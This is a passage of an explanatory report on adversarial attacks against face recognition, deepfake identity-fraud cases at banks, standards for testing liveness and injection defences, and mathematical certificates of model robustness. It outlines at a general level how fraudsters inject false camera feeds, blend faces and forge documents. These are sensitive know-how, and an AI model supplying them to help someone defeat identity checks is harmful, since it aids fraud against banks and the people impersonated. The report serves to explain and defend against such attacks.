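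These results also come from a loose threshold, which would accept 5% of comparisons between different people as matches. At a stricter threshold of 1%, the target matched in 7.3% of frames on one model, 5.5% on another, 2.8% on a third and in no frames on the other two. The frames seem to include weak reflections as well as strong ones, so the rates at full strength could be higher.

The researchers used photographs on a laptop in place of live attackers, and dimmed the screen until the reflected face stood out. They argue that live volunteers would not have changed their conclusions. That seems optimistic, because a real face has depth and a person at a kiosk can't dim their own face.

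Fitzsimmons and Czajka also claim that the reflection defeats two kinds of safeguard. One is the presentation-attack detector, which tries to tell a live face from a false one, such as a photograph or a mask, shown to a real camera. With the reflection at full strength, the three detectors accepted 80 to 95% of the attacked frames as live. But they also accepted 90 to 95% of the frames without any reflection, and those frames were pictures of a laptop screen. A face on a screen is itself a common presentation attack, so the detectors were already failing without the reflection. Adding the reflection made two of the three somewhat more likely to raise an alarm.

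A morph is a picture blended from two people's faces so that both can match it. Four morph detectors missed between 16% and 61% of the attacked frames when set to wrongly flag 3% of genuine pictures. One of them also missed every ordinary morph made for comparison. The reflections rarely worked as morphs, since the recognition models almost never matched them to both faces. Fitzsimmons and Czajka had to train all four morph detectors and two of the presentation-attack detectors themselves, so their results are very weak evidence about commercial detectors.

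### Why an attack fails on another model

Two face recognition models can give the same results on ordinary photographs and still respond differently to an attack, because they rely on different details of the face. Zheng and colleagues tested impersonation stickers designed for ArcFace on three other models. The stickers raised the average similarity to the target by 0.21 on ArcFace, but by only 0.08, 0.12 and 0.10 on the other models.

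The forehead patch seems to contradict this, because it did better on FaceNet, which its designers had never consulted, than on ArcFace. A comparison on stored photographs suggests an explanation. Kaznacheev and colleagues also pasted a piece of a stranger's forehead over each face, with no optimisation at all:

| Digital test on stored photographs | Fooled ArcFace | Fooled FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
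| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| A stranger's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| Optimised patch | 80.7% | 86.4% |

Optimisation added 75 percentage points on the model that supplied the scores but only 18 on the other, FaceNet. Most of the success on FaceNet came from covering the forehead with something that looked like skin. FaceNet is probably easier to fool.

Face paint gave a similar result. Borsukiewicz and colleagues tuned their best pattern on TransFace, a transformer model, yet TransFace was still 90.7% accurate on the painted volunteers. The accuracy of two versions of FaceNet, which were not used to design the pattern, fell to 48.7% and 55.3%. All three transformers stayed above 90%, as did two of the seven older-style networks. An operator's choice of model seems to matter more than whether the attacker has studied that model.

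An attack on a face recognition model can fail if the software around the model changes. Croft and colleagues digitally altered 3,000 photographs of 300 people, so nothing was lost in printing, and attacked the same ArcFace model each time. They varied only the program that finds the face and crops the picture around it, choosing from seven. Nearly every attack worked when the attacker and the system used the same program, but the success rate fell to 22% with the worst mismatch. A slightly different crop shifts and rescales the attacker's pattern, so the model no longer receives the image the attacker designed.

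Attackers can weaken this protection by designing an attack against several programs at once. Croft and colleagues averaged their attack over several face-finding programs, just as other researchers average over poses and lighting, and improved its success on unfamiliar software by up to 27%. Leonenkova and colleagues trained against three recognition models at once. The phone test on a real camera shows that attacks can sometimes transfer to a product whose design the attacker doesn't know, but it covered only one camera.

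### Who gains from dodging

Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that police use face recognition to identify suspects and find missing people. A reliable way to evade it would let a wanted man pass a camera unnoticed, but it would also let someone attend a lawful protest without the authorities adding her name to a list. *AuraMask* (2026), which develops protective filters for photographs shared online, adds that employers use face recognition to monitor staff and undermine unions. Wei and colleagues survey many of the same glasses, masks and projectors as privacy tools.

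The measured success rates are too low for people hiding from face recognition or impersonating someone else to rely on. A person hiding needs the pattern to work in nearly every frame, because the operator may need only one clear match. On ArcFace, the forehead patch left roughly a third of frames correctly identified, or about 20 seconds of each one-minute video. The operator can also keep the footage and search it again with a better model. For an impostor at an unattended door, one accepted frame may be enough. In the reflection test, the model that matched the target in 7.3% of frames did so at least once in 27 of the 100 videos.

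Borsukiewicz and colleagues argue that their paint is of little use to criminals, because covering the face is simpler and hides it better. They see the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive, not to make anyone anonymous. The argument is sensible, but a protester might prefer a scarf to paint for the same reasons. The Luxembourg Army funded the work, and the researchers mention military camouflage as another possible use.

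All of these methods attract attention. A police officer will notice a striped face even if he doesn't know that the stripes confuse an algorithm. Wei and colleagues say that suspicion, legal trouble and unwanted attention determine whether anyone can use such an object in public, however well it works on a model. Researchers rarely measure these problems.

Dodging can also harm a third party. By Wei and colleagues' definition, privacy protection requires that the altered face match neither the wearer nor anyone else. The forehead patch doesn't meet that standard, because in the misidentified frames the model gave a stranger a higher similarity score than the volunteer's own photographs. If this happened in a police search, the stranger could become a suspect.

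## Fraud cases and standard tests of face checks in use

Many banks let new customers prove their identity from home by photographing an identity document and then their own face. In the cases that police and prosecutors have described, fraudsters cheated this check by using software to put another person's features on their own face, or by changing the photograph on the document. None of them used a printed patch or patterned eyeglass frames.

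### Where a false image enters

Customers see only a few steps of a face check. ABN AMRO's help page *Providing your ID* lists them for the Dutch bank's existing customers, who log in, scan their ID and take a selfie. The images then go through several stages before the bank decides.

| Point on the path | What happens there | What an attacker can do there |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the camera | The applicant shows a face and a document | Presentation attack: show a photo, mask, screen or forged card to a real camera |
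| Between the camera and the server | The app or web page collects the images and sends them | Injection attack: replace the camera's signal with false images |
| On the server | Software looks for signs of a fake, then compares the selfie with the document photo | Nothing new, but the false images have to pass here |
| At the decision | Software or an employee accepts, refuses or asks for another check | Try again, perhaps under another name |

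Haider's *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?* gives several examples of injection. The attacker can substitute a virtual camera for the real one, run the app on a simulated phone, alter the app's code, or send doctored images directly to the server. Haider works for a company that sells identity checks, but the distinction he draws is standard. Injection is practical against a bank's remote check because the check relies on the customer's own phone or laptop, which an attacker can modify, whereas an airport controls the camera at its gate.

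Someone opening an account from home also supplies both pictures that the software compares, because the reference photograph is part of the document he sends in. He can change either picture until the two match. In the laboratory attacks, an impostor could change only his own face and had to match a stored photograph.

### The accounts at ABN AMRO

In June 2026 an Amsterdam court sentenced a 34-year-old man to two and a half years in prison, with six months suspended, for using deepfakes (realistic false images made with AI) to open ABN AMRO accounts in other people's names. Prosecutors had alleged 46 accounts, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). The court put the total at 47 and ordered him to pay the bank more than €13,000, according to Security.nl's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*.

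The man sent selfies that blended his face with the face on the identity document. He also pasted photographs of the victims, taken from their social media profiles or an earlier data leak, onto documents. On some documents, he replaced the photograph with a blend of the victim's face and his own.

Blending is so effective because a blended picture can have a template close to both people's. If the templates of two unrelated people are at right angles, their cosine similarity is 0. A blended picture whose template falls exactly halfway between them is 45 degrees from each, so its similarity to both is about 0.71. The forehead stickers of Zheng and colleagues, designed with full knowledge of the model, averaged only 0.30. Real blends won't always land halfway, and a threshold above 0.71 would reject even one that did, but a fraudster can reach a high similarity without knowing anything about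 the model.

The scheme came to light in May 2025, when an internal alert led the bank to an account that someone had opened with a woman's passport and a man's selfie, according to the prosecutors' statement as reported in Security.nl's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank*. The bank's checks had evidently accepted this pair. Perhaps the selfie was a blend that passed the software's check but still looked male to a person. The comparison may also have failed for some ordinary reason, or never run.

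The prosecutors described the method as injecting false biometric data, and said the man had used false videos as well as pictures. He obtained some of the identity documents by advertising an Amsterdam flat on Marktplaats, a Dutch sales website, and asking prospective tenants for a copy of theirs. The court could not establish where he got the rest. Other criminals used the accounts for bank helpdesk fraud, in which a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank and persuades the victim to move money.

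At the hearing in March 2026, the man said that he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had taken over his computer remotely and created the images. Security.nl's *Rechtbank wil extra onderzoek naar oplichting van bank met deepfake-technologie* reports that the court delayed its verdict and gave prosecutors up to three months to find out when and how the files had reached his phone. The files included 39 identity documents, pictures of bank cards and a method for getting round Jumio, a commercial identity-checking platform. He had also asked ChatGPT about evading banks' identity checks. In convicting him, the judge noted that the face shape, hair and beard in the false pictures matched his, and that the backgrounds showed places where he had stayed.

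### The video calls in Murcia

In August 2026 Spanish police arrested a man in Murcia whom they accuse of using a false face over live video to deceive a company that issues electronic certificates. These certificates let their holders sign documents digitally, and the police believe he wanted them for later frauds. A live video call should be harder to cheat than a selfie, because the false face has to move and respond in real time.

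According to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA*, a man made 38 attempts using the identities of more than 30 real people. He held a forged identity card on the calls while software changed his face to match its photograph. He used coloured household lamps to imitate the reflections of a genuine card's security features. On one call the software lagged, and the company's security staff saw his real face for about a second.

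The trade-press article *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* (Biometric Update) calls the case camera injection and argues that injection detection could have stopped the man. The police account doesn't mention injection, but the term fits the altered face, because software that redraws a face during a call has to change the signal after it leaves the camera. The forged card was a presentation attack, since he physically held it up to the lens. A detector that checked only for injected video might have caught the face but would not have flagged the card.

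The lag showed the staff his face, but the police still had to find him. They traced his emails and payments and identified more than 320 phone lines linked to 24 devices. Most of the lines were in stolen names, and he had bought them at shops in Murcia that the police could locate. According to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026), the inquiry began when the company reported a string of suspicious requests, and the police have not said how many of the 38 attempts succeeded. No court has yet tested these accusations.

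### What American banks reported

Bank reports cover more people than the two described above, but in less detail. Banks have to file a report when they suspect certain kinds of crime. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, analysed these reports along with information from law enforcement and public sources. In a November 2024 alert, it said that reports of suspected deepfakes from financial institutions had risen since the start of 2023 (FinCEN, 2024).

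Most of the alert concerns identity documents. Criminals had used AI to alter or invent the pictures on driving licences and passports, sometimes combining them with stolen personal details. Some managed to open accounts and used them to receive and launder money from other frauds, including cheque and loan fraud. Criminals can therefore use a false face for loan fraud without attacking a credit model, by opening an account to receive the money.

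FinCEN recommends live checks by audio or video because a fake may show inconsistencies, such as the lag in Murcia, when it has to respond. It also warns that criminals may try to avoid these checks by claiming repeated technical problems and asking to switch to another means of communication. Its warning signs include a customer who uses a third-party webcam plugin, which can play recorded video in place of the live picture, and a device or location that doesn't fit the identity document. A bank can look for these signs without judging whether a face is real.

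The alert gives no totals, and its evidence consists of suspicions. An employee may mistake a badly lit photograph for a deepfake and report it. Identity fraud also does not require a deepfake. The Spanish newspaper El Faro de Melilla reported a police case in which fraudsters changed the photograph, signature and address on a woman's identity card and used it to open accounts at several banks. The police account mentions the altered card but no deepfake.

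### Why fraudsters replace the whole face

Laboratory attackers usually make only slight changes or alter only the area of a sticker, but these fraudsters had no such limits. Someone who injects a video controls every pixel, and the bank has no genuine version to compare it with. The change can therefore be very large as long as the result looks like an ordinary face, and a proof that covers only tiny changes would not apply.

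Replacing the face also avoids a problem with laboratory stickers, which had difficulty fooling a second model. A good picture of the victim should match the victim's document on any model that works properly. Better face recognition accepts a faithful copy more reliably, so the defence has to check where the picture came from.

This evidence does not rule out criminal use of computed perturbations. A successful attack could leave a file in which the selfie plainly shows a different person from the one in the document, much like the pair of images that exposed the scheme at ABN AMRO. Blending is enough to explain that case, and the court described no gradient attack. But an investigator who found such a file would probably blame a crude fake or a software error, and few banks would have a reason to analyse the pixels.

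### Measuring presentation attacks

Companies that sell face checks often cite a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for measuring how well a system detects presentation attacks. A laboratory presents a set of fakes to the system, then a set of genuine users, and counts the mistakes of each kind. The standard calls the two error rates APCER, for attacks, and BPCER, for genuine users (the "bona fide" ones):

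APCER = attacks of one type classified as genuine / all attacks of that type

BPCER = genuine attempts classified as attacks / all genuine attempts

In an invented test, a laboratory makes 150 attempts with each of three kinds of fake and 1,000 attempts with real users:

| Attempts | Number | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photographs | 150 | 0 accepted | APCER 0% |
| Videos on a screen | 150 | 3 accepted | APCER 2% |
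| Masks | 150 | 24 accepted | APCER 16% |
| Genuine users | 1,000 | 40 rejected | BPCER 4% |

Across all types of attack, the system accepted 27 of 450 fakes, or 6%. The standard calculates a separate rate for each type because an overall average would hide a weakness like the 16% acceptance rate for masks. An attacker will choose the type that works best, so the highest rate is the one that matters to a buyer.

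As with a matching threshold, a stricter setting accepts fewer masks but turns away more customers, so an APCER means little unless the BPCER comes from the same run. A single "accuracy" figure is even less informative. *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox* (Liang, 2026) reports that the financial group Ping An claims over 96% accuracy in a trial conducted by Hong Kong's banking regulator. If a detector were right 96% of the time about both fakes and genuine customers, and 20 of every 10,000 applications were fake, it would catch about 19 fakes and wrongly flag about 399 genuine customers. A detector that accepted everyone would catch no fakes but would be 99.8% accurate.

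Even the 0% for printed photographs doesn't rule out successful fraud. If the system really accepted 2% of them, a test of 150 would still show no mistakes about one time in twenty. Someone who made 38 attempts, as the man in Murcia allegedly did, would then have a 54% chance of getting through at least once, assuming that the attempts are independent and the company doesn't react to the failures. A company that notices repeated attempts from one device can greatly reduce the risk without improving its detector.

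NIST has evaluated presentation-attack and morph detectors submitted by developers. Results for presentation attacks varied widely with the type of fake, and no product was best against all types. Morph detectors that examine a single picture did much worse on morphs made with programs not represented in their training data. Results were more consistent when the detector also had a second, trusted photograph of the person. A remote applicant could supply a false second photograph too, so the bank would need one from another source, such as the digitally signed copy on a passport's chip.

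### Testing for injected images

A system can pass every presentation test and still accept an injected video, because those tests only involve showing things to its camera. In late 2024 CEN, the European standards body, published CEN/TS 18099, a separate specification for testing defences against injection. It leaves presentation attacks to the ISO standard. Haider stresses that a pass under either document does not show that a system resists the attacks covered by the other.

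Injection tests also have more combinations to cover, because the attacker chooses a route into the software as well as a false image to send through it. A defence may recognise a virtual camera but miss an altered app. Haider lists five kinds of tool and three channels (iPhones, Android phones and the web), which makes up to 15 combinations before the tester varies the fake, although some tools don't apply to every channel. A phone app can usually learn more about the device than a web page can, so a good result on phones may not carry over to customers who use a browser.

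Buyers can't assume that every certificate involves such tests. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies authentication products, addresses injection in its face verification requirements, but according to Haider the published version doesn't oblige an independent laboratory to carry out injection attacks. He advises buyers to ask who did the testing, when they did it, and which attacks and devices it covered. The date matters because fraudsters can adopt new tools after testing ends.

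A laboratory that works through a fixed list of attacks can't reproduce an attacker who learns from each refusal and can try again the next day with different lighting, software or documents. A more demanding test would give testers time to study the product and pay them for each success, but the results would depend on the testers' skill and budget, making products harder to compare.

Detecting a fake face is only one part of the check. A detector could correctly report that a live person is in front of a real camera when that person is holding someone else's passport, and the bank would then depend on the face comparison and the document check. A test of the whole procedure would count how many false applications end in an open account, including those that go to an employee. That figure would measure the bank's exposure, but only for its own settings and staff.

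### Counting fraud that nobody noticed

Neither deepfake case yields a success rate. In the ABN AMRO case, the court counted 47 accounts that the man opened, but public reports give no figure for refused applications. In Murcia, the police counted 38 attempts but haven't said how many worked. The two figures can't be combined into a rate because the cases involved different companies and checks.

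Clumsy fraud is also easier to detect. A mismatched selfie exposed one man and a one-second lag revealed the other's face, so better fakes may have gone unnoticed. Suppose criminals open 60 accounts with crude fakes and 40 with good ones, and the bank later discovers 30 of the crude fakes but only two of the good ones. An analyst using only the discovered cases would conclude that 94% of deepfake fraud is crude, when the true share is 60%.

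FinCEN found that banks often detected false documents only when they reviewed an account again, in some cases because its transactions looked suspicious. A bank has less reason to review an account that a criminal rarely uses. Trends in reports are also unreliable, because reports can rise when fraud increases or when staff learn what to look for. FinCEN's alert asked banks to label deepfake reports with a particular phrase, so the number of labelled reports would have grown after November 2024 even if fraud had not.

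Surveys of victims have the same weakness, because victims can't report fakes they didn't notice. In one survey, 12% of American fraud victims in 2025 noticed the use of a deepfake or AI. Biometric Update cites the survey through an executive at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection. It also repeats Interpol's figure that AI played a part in 55% of reported African cybercrime in 2025. That figure covers far more than face checks and also depends on what people reported.

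A bank could get a better estimate by rechecking a random sample of accepted accounts by a different method. This could be a branch visit or a call to a phone number from another source, which Haider suggests for applications that already look doubtful. If a bank rechecked 2,000 random accounts and found four false identities, its best estimate would be 0.2%, with a plausible range of roughly 0.05% to 0.5%. The range would be wider if some customers ignored the request, since impostors have good reason not to respond.

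## Mathematical proofs that a decision cannot be changed

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no input in a stated set changes a model's decision, including inputs that nobody has tried. In contrast, a failed attack on a loan model shows only that one search found no way to change the decision. Similarly, a face check that rejects 150 printed photographs in a test may still accept the next one.

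### What a certificate covers

Let x be the original input, D(x) the model's decision and S(x) a set of altered inputs. A certificate for x is a proof that:

D(x′) = D(x) for every x′ in S(x)

Researchers usually let S(x) contain everything within some distance r of x, and call r the certified radius. They measure distance in two main ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one feature. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If income rises by 0.3 and credit use falls by 0.4, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.4 and the ℓ2 distance is 0.5.

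The proof protects a lender only if S(x), the set of inputs it covers, includes the whole feasible set, meaning everything the attacker could really submit. It doesn't show that the decision was right, because a model can wrongly refuse a good borrower for every input in S(x). Certified accuracy therefore counts only the cases that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate of the stated size.

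Suppose a model judges 90 of 100 loan files correctly. An attack changes the decision on 20 of these, and a verification program proves that another 60 are safe, leaving 10 undecided. The accuracy under attack is 70% and the certified accuracy is 60%. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which would settle those 10 files, from conservative ones, which may fail to certify a file even when no successful attack exists.

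### The scorecard and the bail formula

For the invented scorecard, the proof takes one line. The refused applicant has a score of −0.20 and needs 0. If every feature can move by at most r, her score can rise by at most:

1.2r + 0.8r + 1.0r = 3.0r

The refusal therefore stands for any r below 0.20 / 3.0, or about 0.067. If only income can change, the radius is 0.20 / 1.2, or about 0.17. For ℓ2 distance, Cohen and colleagues give the radius of a linear model as the size of its score divided by the length of its weight vector, which here is 0.20 / 1.755, or 0.114. DeepFool's attack moved the same applicant's file by exactly that distance, so the smallest attack and the largest certified radius are equal, which leaves no case undecided.

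Certified accuracy treats approvals and refusals alike, so a lender would learn more from the share of correct refusals that carry a certificate.

The Public Safety Assessment allows a similar proof by counting points. The violence flag requires four points, and a violent charge adds only two. So if a defendant over 20 has at most one point from his record, no charge that an officer adds to the present case can produce the flag. The proof doesn't cover the final recommendation, which local charge rules can still raise. But those rules are finite lists, so a computer could check every listed charge and find exactly which ones would change a given defendant's result.

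### Bounds for a small neural network

A neural network is harder to check because its neurons switch on and off. The most common kind of neuron, a ReLU, passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise gives 0. This invented credit model has two of them:

h₁ = max(0, income − credit use)

h₂ = max(0, income + credit use)

score = h₁ − 0.5 × h₂ − 0.2

An applicant with an income of 0.5 and credit use of 0.2 scores −0.25, and the lender refuses her. To find out whether she could win approval by moving each feature by up to 0.1, interval bound propagation carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network, one layer at a time:

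| Quantity | Applicant's value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Credit use | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| h₁ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| h₂ | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Score | −0.25 | −0.55 | 0.05 |

The upper bound on the score is 0.05, which is above 0, so the method can't certify the refusal, even though no file within these limits would be approved. The highest-scoring file has an income of 0.6 and credit use of 0.1, and it scores −0.05. The bound is too high because it combines the highest h₁, which requires an income of 0.6, with the lowest h₂, which requires an income of 0.4, and one applicant can't report both.

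Interval bounds prove that this refusal cannot be changed within a radius of 0.083, while the true limit is 0.125. In a deeper network, the same error recurs at every layer, and the bounds can become too wide to prove anything useful.

A solver can get the exact answer by treating each neuron as either on or off. The network is linear within each combination of on and off neurons, so ordinary optimisation finds the highest score there. Two neurons give four combinations, and fifty give up to 2⁵⁰, about a million billion. Good solvers rule out most of these without checking each one, but Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 neuron outputs.

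Another approach is to bound how fast the score can change. If the score changes by at most K, called a Lipschitz constant, for each unit of ℓ2 distance, the decision cannot change within a radius of |score| / K. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid K for the whole network. In the small network, the first layer stretches distances by at most √2 and the second by at most √1.25, so K is 1.58 and the radius is 0.25 / 1.58, or 0.158.

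That radius happens to be exact because the first layer stretches every direction equally. In most networks, one layer stretches a direction that the next one shrinks, so multiplying their maximum stretches greatly overstates K. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids much of this overestimate by building a network from orthogonal matrices, which leave all distances unchanged. This design somewhat limits what the network can learn, but its certificate needs almost no extra computation.

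### Boosted trees

Many credit models add up the outputs of a large number of small decision trees. Boosting builds the trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) gives an exact check for the simplest version, in which each tree is a "stump" that tests one condition, such as whether income is at least 0.15. Because an ℓ∞ limit lets each feature move independently, the program can group the stumps by feature, find the worst value of each feature separately, and add up the results. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of stumps.

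Larger trees split on several features, so the features can no longer be analyzed separately. For these, Andriushchenko and Hein find the worst reachable outcome in each tree and add up the results. This bound is quick to compute but conservative, for the same reason as interval bounds. Suppose an applicant scores −0.5 and her income of 0.1 can change by up to 0.1 in either direction. One tree would add 0.3 if her income were above 0.15, and another would add 0.3 if it were below 0.05. The bound counts both increases and reaches 0.1, but no single income meets both conditions, so her true maximum is −0.2.

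Kantchelian and colleagues had earlier found exact answers by writing the whole set of trees as an optimisation problem, with whole-number variables for the choice of branches. Andriushchenko and Hein note that this exact approach doesn't scale to large sets of trees and that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

The method also trains trees to improve the bound. Its results, from 2019, are now dated, but they show how much the robust error depends on the task. The error was 12.5% on handwritten digits at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and 74.7% on small colour photographs at a radius of only about 0.03. The method assumes continuous features, so a lender would need to handle categories such as the purpose of the loan separately.

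### Why exact checking is hard

An adversarial example is easy to confirm by running the model on it and checking the output. Nobody knows an equally short way to confirm, for every network, that none exists. Problems of this kind belong to a class called co-NP, and the hardest of them are co-NP-complete. A fast method for one co-NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of them, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

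Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to make each letter true or false so that every condition in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is met. The network has one input for each letter and outputs the number of conditions met. Rounding inputs that fall between true and false never lowers the output. For a puzzle with 20 letters and 80 conditions, the network needs only 241 neurons beyond its inputs, and a proof that its output always stays below 80 is a proof that the puzzle has no solution. A program that could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle.

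Wurm proves that three other properties are exactly as hard to check as a bound on the output. These include monotonicity, which means that the score moves only one way as a given feature rises, and counterfactual fairness, which means that the decision would stay the same if a protected trait such as race were different. A program that checks output bounds can therefore also check monotonicity without modification.

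These results describe the worst case. A result by Soltanalian, cited by Wurm, suggests that exact verification is hard for more than a few contrived networks. Adding a little random noise to every weight does not make it fast on average, unless a widely held assumption about computation is false.

Proofs are more promising for small models. They are easy for the scorecard because the problems studied before Wurm's paper are all tractable for purely linear networks. Some credit networks are also so small that a hardness theorem has very little bearing on them. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, found that a single layer of two neurons was enough for an ordinary network on two public credit datasets. They used smooth neurons instead of ReLUs, but the network is the same size as the one in the invented example.

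### Monotonic credit models

Lenders already use models that provably obey monotonic constraints, such as a rule that a higher card balance must never improve an applicant's score. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, calls boosted trees with these constraints the "de facto standard" in credit modelling, but does not count the lenders that use them. Tan argues that the constraints must hold for every possible input, since a model that breaks them is unacceptable however accurate it is.

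The proof works by composition. If no step of a calculation gives a lower output for a higher input, neither does the whole calculation. Suppose a lender summarises three monthly balances of $200, $500 and $300 by their maximum and by a running total that halves each month before adding the new balance. The maximum is $500 and the running total is $600. If the second balance had been $600, the maximum would be $600 and the running total $650. Neither summary can fall when a balance rises, so a risk score that increases with both can't fall either. The modeller builds this property into each step, so no solver is needed.

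Monotonicity also makes other certificates easy to compute. Suppose that a higher income can only help an applicant, while higher credit use and more late payments can only hurt her. Among all the files within an ℓ∞ radius r, the one with the highest income, the lowest credit use and the fewest late payments must have the highest score. The lender runs the model once on that file, and if the model still refuses, it would refuse every other file in the set. On the scorecard with r = 0.06, the most favourable file scores −0.02, which proves that no change within that radius can reverse the refusal. One run would also be enough for a monotonic model with a thousand trees.

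This shortcut needs a constraint on every feature the attacker can change. A category such as loan purpose has no natural order, so the lender would have to repeat the run for each option. The most favourable file may also be impossible, for example because its debt-to-income ratio contradicts its income. The check would then be conservative but still valid.

A model trained on monotonic data may not be monotonic itself. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) gives an example with five bank customers, in which a higher income or a longer contract never goes with a smaller loan. A decision tree can classify all five correctly and still assign a "high" loan to someone with an income of $30,000 and a contract length of 9, but only a "medium" loan if the contract length is 10. An applicant who discovered this could get a larger loan by understating the length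 of her contract.

Sharma and Wehrheim used a logic solver to find the contradiction. When they cannot inspect a model, they train a decision tree to imitate it, use the solver to search the tree for violations of monotonicity, and test those violations on the real model. A violation that also occurs in the real model proves that the model is not monotonic. If the solver finds none, that proves only that the tree is monotonic.

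The two-neuron network also breaks the rule. A higher income raises the score near the refused applicant, but it can lower the score elsewhere. For someone with an income of 0.1 and credit use of 0.4, h₁ is 0 and the score is −0.45. Raising the income to 0.2 lowers the score to −0.50. Chen and Ye warn that a modeller has to check the slope at every possible input, not just at the customers in the data. Their own model gives each feature its own small network and adds the results, so they only have to check one curve per feature. They test each curve at evenly spaced points, which is convincing for a smooth curve but isn't a complete proof without a limit on how much the slope can change between points.

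The constraint seems to reduce accuracy very little. Chen and Ye found that their monotonic model was as accurate as an unconstrained network on both credit datasets, and that the standard models often violated the rule.

### What monotonicity leaves open

Monotonicity prevents applicants from raising a score through changes that should never help, such as hiding income, running up debt or missing another payment. It does not protect against an overstated salary, and it guarantees that a higher stated income never lowers the score.

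A proof that a model is monotonic in each feature may also not cover changes that affect two features at once. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, describe a model that is monotonic in each of two counts, one of payments 30 to 59 days late and the other of payments more than 60 days late. A borrower with one of each has a predicted default probability of 0.5. If she waits another month before paying the more recent debt, she has two payments more than 60 days late and none in the milder category, and her predicted probability falls to 0.4.

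To close this gap, Chen and Ye add pairwise monotonicity, which requires a more serious event to count for at least as much as a milder one. They also apply it to models of reoffending, where an extra felony should raise the predicted risk at least as much as an extra misdemeanour. That seems fair if the charges are accurate. But if an officer inflates a misdemeanour to a felony, the inflated charge can never lower the score under this rule.

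Monotonicity therefore complements a limit on false entries but doesn't replace one. If a model ignores every changeable feature, like the baseline that Kireev and colleagues tested, changing those features provably can't alter its decisions, but the model also loses any true information they contain.

### Randomised smoothing

Face recognition networks are usually far too large to check exactly, and there is no reason that making a pixel brighter or darker should always help or always hurt a match. The main alternative is randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's predictions. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) concludes that smoothing seems to scale better to large models and datasets than other kinds of certificate.

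The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to every value in each copy, and runs the model on all of them. The most common answer becomes the decision. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. If there are only two possible answers, the decision is the same for every change with an ℓ2 length below:

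σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.16.

The proof asks how badly a model could behave given only its value of p. When an attacker shifts the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Some copies leave the region where the model gives the winning answer. Cohen and colleagues show that the largest possible loss occurs when a flat boundary, at right angles to the shift, separates the two answers. To hold a share p of the original cloud, that boundary must lie σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from the original image. After the shift, the winning answer keeps at least this share of the copies:

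Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ / σ)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed share falls as follows:

| Length of the change | Guaranteed share of noisy copies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 50% |

The winning answer keeps its majority until the shift reaches the boundary, so the radius is the distance to the boundary. With more than two answers, the radius becomes σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up.

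Cohen and colleagues also prove that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. For a linear model, smoothing gives the exact distance to the boundary. If a lender smoothed the scorecard with σ = 0.1, 87.3% of the noisy files would lead to a refusal, and the formula would give 0.114 again.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the system estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. The certificate is then valid with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) say in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that this typically takes tens of thousands of runs for each image. More runs increase the radius only slowly. If 100 noisy copies all gave the same answer, the radius at σ = 0.5 would be 0.75. With 10,000 unanimous copies it would be 1.60, and with a million about 2.17.

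*Position* (2025) explains that the certificate applies to the smoothed model, not the original. A company that certified the smoothed model but used the original to save computing time would have no guarantee.

Discarding some of the noisy copies can also invalidate the proof. A face system might do this if it ignored copies in which its software found no face. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) constructs a case in which the model keeps only the copies that it classifies with more than 90% confidence. Of these, 57.6% are classified as the winning answer, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the decision changes at a distance of 0.10, because shifting the input also changes which copies are kept. Counting the discarded copies in the total gives the correct radius of 0.10. Khilji and colleagues also found that decisions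 changed within the radii claimed for a filter that other researchers had released.

### Eyeglass frames and patches

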